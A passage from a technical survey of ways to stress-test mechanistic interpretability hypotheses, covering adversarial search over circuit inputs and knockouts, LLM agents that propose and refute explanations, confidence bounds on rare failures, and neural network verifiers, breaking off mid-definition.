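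The million pairs were also sampled at random, without a search for higher divergence, so the true maximum over the same templates may be higher than 14.64. A search could start from the Tiffany sentence and change one name, place or object at a time, keeping each change that raises the divergence.

Researchers can also work out difficult inputs from the hypothesis itself. The IOI circuit finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name as well. In a story where John and Mary go to a store and John then gives someone milk, they inserted "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% in a control where the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. The hypothesis correctly predicted this weakness. However, the S-Inhibition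 Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the hypothesis does not cover.

### Varying the source input

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs the search found share one corrupted input, a function whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", even though the clean input has no such parameter. Components outside the circuit must therefore be able to carry a parameter name to the output. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for a general pattern behind the docstring failures but could not confirm one statistically.

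These results depend on how freely a search may choose the source. The researchers who found the circuits had used more closely matched pairs. In the IOI task, the corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the clean one, and only the names differed. In the docstring task only the parameter names differed, and in the greater-than task the event and the century stayed the same. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the ground that the proposed IOI algorithm never uses the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should not matter. They also repeated the experiment with a million matched pairs per task:

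| Circuit, matched pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Most of the average error in the first experiment therefore came from the free pairing. The IOI circuit still fails badly on some matched pairs, and its largest divergence is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, up from 5.6 in the first experiment. In one failure, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the circuit completes "Jacob gave a necklace to" with "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the paper lists, the circuit names the giver instead of the recipient, and in eight of them the gift is romantic. These failures are stronger evidence against the circuit than the larger numbers from free pairing, because matched pairs follow the rule that researchers used to find the circuit.

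The greater-than circuit did best in both experiments. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso attribute its largest divergences to the number of permitted answers. After 1694 only five endings are correct (95 to 99), while the corrupted years all end in 01 and permit 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over the permitted endings, the divergence between the two outputs would be log(98/5) ≈ 2.98, a little over half of the observed 5.31. The number of permitted answers also does not explain why the divergence for matched pairs, whose corrupted years end in 01 too, never exceeds 0.60 and is largest for years ending in 20 and 80.

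Some of the outputs published for free pairing do not seem to match their listed divergences. One of the ten worst IOI pairs has a divergence of 13.35, yet the circuit and the full model have the same most probable next word, "Erica". When the full model gives one word nearly all the probability, the divergence is roughly the negative log of the circuit's probability for that word. A divergence of 13.35 would then mean that the circuit gives "Erica" a probability of about 1 in 600,000. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its most probable token must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. One of the worst greater-than pairs has a divergence of 5.13, yet the circuit's two highest logits are within 0.02 of the full model's.

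The outputs come from a separate run, which may explain the mismatch, but the paper does not discuss it. The outputs listed for matched pairs are consistent with their divergences, so the figures for those pairs are safer to rely on until someone repeats the experiment.

### Varying the set of components knocked out

A circuit can produce a behaviour on its own and still leave out half of the mechanism. If two groups of heads do the same job and either group is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them works perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether the IOI circuit and the full model stay similar when an experimenter removes the same heads from both. Let C be the circuit, M the full model, K a set of heads in the circuit, and F the average gap between the two names' logits. The search looks for the set K with the largest incompleteness score,

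$$\big|\,F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\,\big|.$$

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, and scoring each one means running two models on a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to choose K that took less computation. They drew sets at random, removed whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Mover Heads, and ran a greedy search. The greedy search starts with an empty set. At each step it draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random, computes the score for adding each one to K, and adds the head that gives the highest score. They ran it ten times and kept the five sets with the highest scores.

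The random sets and the whole classes all had small scores, which suggested the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original gap of 3.56. Removing those heads therefore affects the circuit and the full model very differently. The sets are hard to interpret because they mix heads with different roles. One contains two Name Mover Heads, two heads that help detect the repeated name, and one that attends to the previous word.

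Wang and colleagues ran the same search on a simpler circuit without the backup heads. By itself, this circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's average gap, closer than the 26-head circuit, which came within 0.46. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large scores, so the maximum alone gave no reason to prefer the more complete one. The score also compares averages over sentences, so errors on individual sentences can cancel.

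Greedy search can miss failures that appear only when redundant components are removed together. Suppose heads A and B are in the circuit, D is outside it, and any one of the three is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing A or B alone changes neither the circuit's behaviour nor the model's. Removing both makes the circuit fail, but the model still produces the behaviour through D. At the first step, A and B each have a score of 0, so the scores give the search no basis for choosing either.

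Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute incompleteness mostly to arrangements like this one, which they call OR gates. Trying every combination of components would reveal every OR gate but takes far too long, so they suggest running two kinds of intervention. The usual kind starts from a normal run and replaces components with their corrupted values. If A and B are redundant, replacing A alone changes nothing because B still works. The reverse kind starts from a corrupted run and restores normal values. Restoring either A or B alone then brings the behaviour back, which reveals the redundancy without a search over pairs. If the behaviour needs both A and B (an AND gate), the usual kind finds them and the reverse kind does not. Chen and colleagues prove these results for gates that connect directly to the output, and say that it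 becomes difficult to draw conclusions about a gate in isolation when further gates lie in between.

They also share a concern about testing only a small sample of the possible sets K, and adopt another measure of completeness from earlier work. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check how much the model's output changes. This takes one test instead of a search, and it exposes any backup outside the circuit that can take over the entire task. But it can't replace testing the circuit by itself. If a behaviour needs both A and B, a circuit that contains only A passes because removing A destroys the behaviour, even though A can't produce it alone.

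### Searching over partial knockouts with gradients

Greedy search adds or removes whole components. If an experimenter can also turn components down by degrees, they can use gradient ascent, which calculates how the error would change with each setting and adjusts all the settings at once in the direction that raises the error.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses such a search on a language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each of 24 weight matrices into a sum of simple parts, with about 10,000 parts in use overall. A second network predicts how important each part is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, only 205 parts have any predicted importance at a given position. The hypothesis is that the other parts can be removed at that position without affecting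 the output.

Removing all the unimportant parts together is too weak a test of this, because two parts with opposite effects can cancel. The output then stays the same if both disappear and changes if only one does. An earlier version of the method, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), therefore already required that experimenters could remove the unimportant parts completely, partly or in any combination. It checked this with random amounts. VPD adds an adversary that chooses the amounts. For a part with importance g, the remaining strength is

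$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1.$$

A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, and a part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The adversary uses gradient ascent to find values of r that maximise the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. If a value of r leaves the permitted range, the adversary resets it to the nearest allowed value.

Random amounts made the model only slightly worse, raising its average loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did much more damage, and the divergence grew with the number of steps, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.26 after 160 and 40.22 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, far below the last two results. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so 40.22 is only a lower bound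 on the worst case.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not conclude that the decomposition is wrong, because they consider robustness against every possible setting too strict a requirement. A network may contain many small circuits that are inactive on a given input and add only a little noise. If 10,000 such circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to some quantity at random, their sum is typically about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a sum of about 5, fifty times as large. The network never produces such a sum, and most people would still call these circuits unimportant for that input.

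They make the adversary use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch to keep it from exploiting noise in this way. Noise differs from text to text, so values that do harm on many texts probably point to a systematic flaw. Sharing the values also makes the search more relevant to the practical uses they have in mind, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, where an engineer would apply one change to the whole model and want to know whether it affects texts on other subjects. However, the search can miss a part that matters for only one text.

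No theory specifies how many steps the adversary should take, so the number is a matter of judgement. The decomposition looks fairly robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160. During training, the adversary takes only three steps for each update of the decomposition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also uses three in its implementation of VPD. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new adversary on every batch and give it more steps, because the old one may have become stuck during training at settings where small changes no longer increase the error. When they trained without any adversary, later searches found settings that made the output worse than random.

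### Letting an adversary choose a second hypothesis

Causal scrubbing also makes all its permitted swaps together, so opposite effects can cancel there too. One of its developers has proposed letting an adversary narrow down the swaps by choosing a second hypothesis. The test then makes only the swaps that both hypotheses permit. If the original hypothesis is true, all of these swaps are harmless, so no choice of second hypothesis can change the result.

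Suppose a hypothesis treats two parts as irrelevant, but one adds some number to the output and the other subtracts the same number. If both parts take their values from the same random input, the effects cancel and the hypothesis passes. The adversary can choose a second hypothesis under which the first part matters. Then only the second part changes, which changes the output.

This does not always prevent the cancellation between inputs, where swaps improve some answers and worsen others. In an earlier example, a network adds 2 to every correct sum, and the false hypothesis is that it ignores a fourth number, which is −1 or +1. A second hypothesis can rule out some of the swaps, but among those that remain, replacing −1 with +1 is as likely as the reverse. One raises the error by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, so the average error stays at the original network's 2.

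In the earlier two-bit example, the network outputs the first bit, but under the hypothesis it outputs the second. Another hypothesis can expose the error by allowing swaps only when the second bit is 0. The network gets the two inputs with that value right, and the swaps raise their average loss from 0 to 0.5. The other two inputs keep their loss of 1, so the overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

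To prevent this kind of cancellation reliably, the adversary has to choose the actual replacement for each input, and the researcher has to report the worst result. The table shows the highest average loss that each kind of adversary can reach in the two examples.

| Who chooses the replacement values | Two-bit network (original loss 0.5) | Network that adds 2 (original loss 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: random swaps | 0.5 | 2 |
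| An adversary that picks a second hypothesis | 0.75 | 2 |
| An adversary that picks one value for all inputs | 0.5 | 3 |
| An adversary that picks the worst value for each input | 1 | 3 |

The last method works because the adversary can always leave an input as it is. The loss under the adversary is therefore at least the original loss on every input, so no improvement on one input can offset harm on another. The average loss under the adversary equals the original average only if no permitted swap raises the loss on any input. The losses must be compared input by input, not by their maximums, because the two-bit network already has a loss of 1 on half of its inputs, and its largest loss is 1 with or without the adversary.

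An adversary that looks for higher loss would still miss a swap that only ever lowers it, although such a swap also shows that the hypothesis is wrong. Maximising the difference between the original and altered outputs instead would catch it. The search is also much larger than ordinary scrubbing. With ten replaced parts and 1,000 possible sources for each, there are 10³⁰ combinations for every input, so in practice the adversary would need a greedy or gradient-based method and could miss the worst combination.

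### Language-model agents that propose and refute

In the searches so far, people wrote the hypothesis and a fixed procedure looked for failures. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave both jobs to a language model. Their system, HyVE, receives a circuit and a few example inputs and outputs from the model being studied, and has to explain what each component does. For each component, it first examines the activations and proposes a role. It then plans an intervention, predicts the result, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the outcome supports or refutes the proposal. Ambiguous results count as refutations. After a refutation, the system proposes another role based on what it has ruled out. It tries at most three roles per component, and if all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative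 explanation.

One test used a circuit from a small transformer that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE's hypothesis was that an early component detects "x". When HyVE replaced the component's output on an "x" with its output on another token, the transformer's final answer moved 97% of the way to what it would have been without the "x". The reverse swap had 99% of the expected effect.

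Khan and colleagues ran the system on 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, so the roles of their 163 components are known. The system had to choose one of five role labels for each component and describe the task of each circuit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four language models under test, graded all the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. People rated the test plans for 17 components from 0 (does not test the hypothesis) to 2 (tests it fully).

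| Language model | Correct role labels | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error | Rating of test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The three commercial models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, so most problems arose in testing. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Other plans tested only part of the claim. In a circuit that flags spam words, one proposal was that a component combines information from earlier tokens. The plan was to disable a neuron and look for a drop in performance, but performance would drop whether or not the component combines anything.

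When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But a correct description does not show that an agent tried to refute it. Claude Code intervened in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the model.

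HyVE's attempts at refutation are also limited, because it stops at the first experiment that supports a proposal and does not search for the inputs on which the proposal does worst. The same language model also proposes the role, designs the test and judges the result, so a mistaken assumption can pass from one step to the next. This may have happened when Khan and colleagues tried the system on ten components of Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model, that take part in adding three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations correct and two partly correct. They rated six of GPT-5.4's correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had described the most tasks correctly on the small transformers, but here the judges rated one of its explanations correct, two partly correct and seven wrong. When a component's activations correlated with the answer, Gemini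 often concluded that the component causes the answer.

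## What samples can establish about rare failures

A random sample of 100 swaps on the digit adder has a 0.9802¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5% chance of missing the defect, in which case the false hypothesis would get a perfect score. A larger sample makes this less likely, but the necessary size depends on how rare the failures are, which the researcher does not know.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose n independent tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate is π, this result has probability (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls as π rises. It reaches 5% when

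$$(1-\pi)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − π) is close to −π for small π. If the failure rate were above the limit, n successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the researcher can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the limit. After 100 successful swaps on the digit adder, the limit is 2.95%, which is above the true rate of 1.98%. Ruling out a rate of 1.98% takes 150 swaps without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

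Medical researchers use the same rule for small trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, discuss a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the upper limit on the rate with the treatment is 28% at 90% confidence, which is below 31%. They warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless.

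The rule assumes that the researcher chose the hypothesis and the number of tests before testing began. If the researcher adjusts a map until every sampled swap succeeds, those swaps no longer test it. Trying many hypotheses causes a similar problem. Of 100 hypotheses that each fail on 3% of swaps, about five will pass 100 random swaps by luck. To keep the overall risk of a false claim at 5%, the researcher can allow each of the 100 hypotheses a risk of 0.05%, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

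### Why a sample cannot bound the largest error

Two networks can pass every test in a sample with identical results, even though one of them is wrong by 1,000 on an untested swap. Any error bound calculated from the sample alone is the same for both networks, so a bound below 1,000 is wrong for the network with the failure. Choosing the tests at random does not solve this, because n random tests miss a bad swap of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. If a version of the digit adder failed on only one of its million pairs, 100,000 random swaps would miss the failure about 90% of the time.

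Random samples can bound the maximum error only with further assumptions. If we know that every possible test has at least a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, three million random tests will include any particular failure with at least 95% probability. For the digit adder, checking every pair once takes fewer tests. A bound on how fast the error can change between neighbouring inputs would also help, and proofs can provide such bounds for every input.

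One can also extrapolate from a sample by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size, so one can fit its formulas to the largest observed values. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this approach to forecast how the risk of undesired outputs grows as a model receives more queries. The forecasts assume that the evaluation queries capture the behaviour of the tail and that later queries come from the same distribution. The first assumption can fail if some components of a network do nothing until a rare word appears, because errors on sentences without that word may not indicate what happens when it appears.

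### An upper bound on a percentile

A sample can bound the error on all but a small share of tests, though it can't bound the largest error. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso estimate such a bound by drawing n independent tests and sorting their errors from smallest to largest. Let x_p be the true p-th percentile, so a share p of all possible tests have errors no larger than x_p. The estimate x̂_p is the sampled error with rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The safety margin ε raises the estimate, making it more likely to be a valid upper bound on x_p.

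The estimate is too low only if at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ of the sampled errors fall below the true percentile. Each one does so with probability p, so their number follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=F\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\;p\big).$$

Here F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p.

If p = 0.99, ε = 0.005 and n = 1,049, then (p + ε)n is about 1,043.8, so the estimate is the 1,044th smallest error, or the sixth largest. On average, about 10.5 of the sampled errors come from the worst 1% of tests. The sixth largest is too low only if five or fewer do, which has a probability of just under 5%. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of all tests have an error above the sixth largest in the sample, but those errors can be of any size.

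With fewer tests, a researcher can use the largest error in the sample as an upper bound on the 99th percentile. This bound is too low only if the whole sample misses the worst 1% of tests. That has probability 0.99ⁿ, so 299 tests are enough for 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure rule with "failure" redefined as an error among the worst 1%. The larger sample gives a tighter bound because one or two extreme errors no longer determine it. It requires 1,049 tests with the exact binomial formula, but would require 59,915 with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average.

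In the experiment with matched pairs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew all one million pairs independently, so by the formula it is practically certain that at most one in 1,000 matched IOI pairs has a divergence above 5.34, even though the largest in the sample was 8.83. They also claim near certainty for the 99.99th percentile with ε = 0.0005, but p + ε is then greater than 1, so no sampled error has the required rank. A smaller ε would fix this.

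### A million crossed pairs

The million pairs in the main experiment are not independent, because each of the 1,000 clean inputs appears in 1,000 of them. One unusual input can produce 1,000 large errors, and an input missing from the sample appears in none of the pairs.

If we draw 100 bases and 100 sources for the digit adder and test all 10,000 combinations, we find no failures when none of the 200 inputs begins with two nines. The probability of this is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13.4%, almost exactly the same as the probability of finding no failures in 100 independent swaps. With 10,000 independent swaps, that probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷.

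uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore count the million pairs as only 1,000 samples, which they consider an underestimate. The bound on the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005 then holds with 93.4% confidence. Strictly, the formula applies to 1,000 pairs in which no input occurs twice, so the safest course is to calculate the bound from such a subset and use the other pairs to look for counterexamples.

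### Intervals that remain valid under repeated checking

Researchers often look at the results while a test is still running, and may then stop once the score is high enough or concentrate on the kinds of swap that have already failed. Either habit can make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. The method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (CIF; Asiaee, 2026) allows both.

First, the researcher declares the average to be estimated, θ. Like the expected error, θ is the average of a score Y over inputs drawn from a distribution P and interventions drawn from a distribution Q. Each test's score is between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 when the network and the hypothesis disagree and 0 when they agree, then 1 − θ is the IIA. Asiaee calls 1 − θ the fidelity, including when Y measures disagreement in other ways.

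When the number of tests is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the sample average with half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the permitted chance of error. For 5,000 tests and δ = 5%, the half-width is 0.019. According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), such a guarantee is valid only at a sample size chosen before seeing any data. Each additional look gives chance another opportunity to produce a misleading interval. Someone who checks a standard 95% interval after every test and never stops is in fact certain to see it exclude the true average at some point.

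A confidence sequence solves this problem by providing an interval Cₙ after every test such that

$$\Pr\big(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

The researcher can then stop at any time and for any reason. The simplest construction divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving each n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the first interval gets 3.04% and the second 0.76%. After 5,000 tests, the half-width is 0.046, about 2.4 times the half-width for a fixed sample size. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives narrower intervals, less than twice as wide as standard ones.

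CIF also uses a tighter method from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). For every candidate value m of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m. Before test t, the gambler chooses a stake λ_t, and after the test the capital grows or shrinks by the factor

$$1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-m).$$

If m is the true average, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method therefore discards every m for which the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The remaining values form the interval.

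To certify a fidelity of at least 90% when no test fails, we need to rule out a disagreement rate of m = 0.1. Asiaee limits stakes to between −½ and ½, and at −½ every successful test multiplies the capital by 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 1.05. The stake starts at 0 and takes three tests to reach its limit, so the capital passes 20 on the 64th test. Asiaee reports the same number for a control in which the two networks are identical, while the simpler construction needed 889. Under the zero-failure rule, 29 tests would be enough, but only if the researcher commits to that number in advance.

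To check the guarantee, Asiaee looked at the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Across 500 such runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

### Searching for failures without biasing the average

Once some swaps have failed, a researcher may want to try more like them. If the researcher then averages all the results, the failure rate comes out too high, because the sample contains too many difficult swaps. CIF corrects for this with importance weights. At each step, it draws the intervention from a mixture,

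$$Q'_t=(1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\,G_t,$$

where Q is the declared distribution and G_t favours likely failures. G_t can depend on all earlier results, but the researcher must choose it before seeing the current one. CIF multiplies the score for intervention i by the weight

$$w_t=\frac{Q(i)}{Q'_t(i)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The limit holds because the mixture gives every intervention at least 1 − α times its declared probability. Without the mixture, a single test could receive a very large weight.

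For the digit adder, suppose α is 0.5 and G_t always samples a source that begins with two nines. Such sources then come from the mixture with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.505 instead of 0.01. Bases still come from the declared distribution, because CIF adapts only the interventions.

| Failing combination | Share of tests under the mixture | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source begins with two nines, base does not | 0.99 × 0.505 = 0.49995 | 0.01/0.505 = 0.0198 | 0.0099 |
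| Base begins with two nines, source does not | 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.00495 | 0.99/0.495 = 2 | 0.0099 |
| Total | 0.5049 | | 0.0198 |

An unweighted average would put the failure rate at about 50%, while the weighted average has the correct expected value, 1.98%. The search is also much better at finding a counterexample, because about half of its tests fail instead of one in fifty.

But these extra failures don't make the estimate of the average more precise. The variance of one weighted test is 0.0196, slightly more than the 0.0194 of an ordinary random swap. Half of the true failure rate comes from bases that begin with two nines. The search does not make these bases more common, and each failure from them now counts double.

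CIF's certificate concerns an average rather than a worst case, so it does not rule out rare failures. If the search finds a counterexample, the researcher has to report it separately, because its weight in the average may be tiny.

### What the certificates show in practice

Asiaee tested CIF on simplified digit classifiers that, like those in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, keep only some of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every retained unit had a fixed probability, the swap probability, of receiving its value from another image. The table gives results for networks that kept 256 units. The last two columns show the number of tests needed to certify at least 90% fidelity at a swap probability of 0.1.

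| How the network was simplified | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 | Tests, simple sequence | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Replace units with weighted sums | 0.984 | 0.559 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 | 3,549 | 249 |

The same simplified network has a fidelity of 0.990 when a typical test swaps about 26 of its units and 0.689 when it swaps about 128. Each score is correct for its own intervention distribution. At a swap probability of 0.5, none of the simplified networks reached a fidelity of 0.90, and the choice of disagreement measure also matters more. In a separate comparison at that probability, fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted changed answers and 0.578 with a capped KL divergence, and the two intervals did not overlap.

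The width of the intervals can determine whether one method counts as better than another. On the same swaps, the weighted sums had a disagreement rate 0.033 lower than random removal did. The simple sequence gives a margin of ±0.067, which is too wide to show which method has the lower rate. Betting narrows the margin to ±0.016, which is enough to show that the weighted sums do.

A fourth method, hard pruning, kept 384 units and still had a fidelity of about 0.10, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. Removing the same number of units at random gave 0.988. Asiaee does not explain the difference, which could come from the choice of units or from a mistake in the code, and a valid interval does not help a reader tell which.

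Directed sampling made certification slower. For the network without its least variable units, Asiaee used a mixture with α = 0.3 that favoured swaps of units with large outgoing weights. Certifying 90% took 131 tests instead of 64. An appendix adds a second directed sampler, which learns from earlier failures, and compares median results over five runs:

| Claim to establish | Random swaps | Favour large weights | Learn from failures |
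|---|---|---|---|
| A fidelity of about 0.55 is below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| A fidelity of about 0.92 is at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that directed sampling is more useful for exposing failures than for certifying high fidelity. The sampler that learns from failures came much closer to random swaps on the first task and was faster in three of the five runs, but random swaps still had the lower median. Almost half of random swaps fail in that task, so the result is weak evidence about rare failures, where directed search could help most.

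Asiaee also evaluated IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small. In these tests, the model processes a corrupted prompt while the circuit's heads receive the activations they had on the clean prompt. With g for the gap between the two names' logits, the score is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Mean recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. With betting, every circuit reached a certified mean of 0.90 within 118 tests. For 0.95, the 13-head circuit needed 357 tests and the 7-head circuit 1,545.

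A mean recovery of 0.95 still allows up to 5% of prompts to show no recovery. Because scores are cut off at 0, a patch that makes the model strongly prefer the wrong name also scores the same as a patch that does nothing. A high certified mean therefore doesn't rule out severe failures on individual sentences, like those the search over IOI prompts found.

### Estimating very small failure rates

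Importance sampling can estimate the rate of failures that are too rare for random tests to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this for unusual outputs by drawing inputs that are more likely to produce the output, then reweighting the results. The same calculation would work for disagreements between a network and a hypothesis if the researcher knows which inputs are more likely to produce them.

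Steering a model toward rare failures can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often they occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. To estimate such rates more efficiently, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, mixed the altered model with the original, and reweighted the answers. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

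When importance sampling is poorly guided, its estimate is usually zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small transformers. For the rarest ones, importance sampling over input texts often found no text that produced the output. Such an estimator can still be unbiased. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, 999 out of 1,000 runs might give an estimate of 0 and the other an estimate of 0.001. The average is correct, but a researcher who does one run will almost certainly conclude that the failure never happens.

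Parulekar and Liu instead search among activations and approach the rare output in stages. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, which a moderate sample can estimate. Their method draws activations from a fitted statistical model, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate. An earlier method splits real activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent, which tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu found that their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the earlier one could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit.

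## Proved bounds over whole sets of inputs and activations

A proof can establish a limit on the error for untested inputs, which a sample or a search cannot do. For the digit adder, checking every swap amounts to a proof, but pixels and activations vary continuously, so nobody can list every case. Researchers instead use a neural network verifier, a program that analyzes a whole set of inputs at once. When it succeeds, it gives a certified bound, a limit on the error for every member of the set.

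### How a verifier bounds an output

The user gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs, and a condition that the output must never meet, such as "the error is above 0.1". Many verifiers go through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a simple shape that contains every activation pattern the inputs can produce. They then check whether the final shape overlaps the forbidden outputs.

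Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the network outputs x. This is true, so the error ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is always 0. We want to prove a bound on this error for every x between −1 and 1.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and subtracting x widens the range to [−2, 2]. The certified bound is 2 although the true error is 0, because the intervals do not record that all three terms depend on the same x.

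Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a shape called a zonotope, which does record such dependence. It expresses each quantity as a linear function of shared variables, plus error terms with known ranges. For x between −1 and 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac14\pm\tfrac14,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=-\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac14\pm\tfrac14.$$

The difference is x ± ½, and subtracting x leaves ±½, so the bound falls from 2 to ½. It is still not 0 because the zonotope treats the two error terms as independent.

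A verifier can also split the input set, a method called branch and bound. Two pieces give the exact answer here. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU term is x and the second is 0, so the error is exactly 0, and a similar calculation covers x between −1 and 0. But a network with n ReLU units can need up to 2ⁿ pieces, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A large certified bound is not evidence of a large error, since the hypothesis in the example is exactly right and still has a bound of 2.

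### Circuits that stay faithful over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in small vision networks. Write G(z) for the full network's output on the input z, and C(z | α) for the circuit's output when the components outside it have the activations α. A circuit is input-robust if

$$\big\|C(z\mid\alpha)-G(z)\big\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every input }z\in Z.$$

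Here α is fixed (Hadad and colleagues set it to zero), and Z contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel. A circuit is patching-robust if

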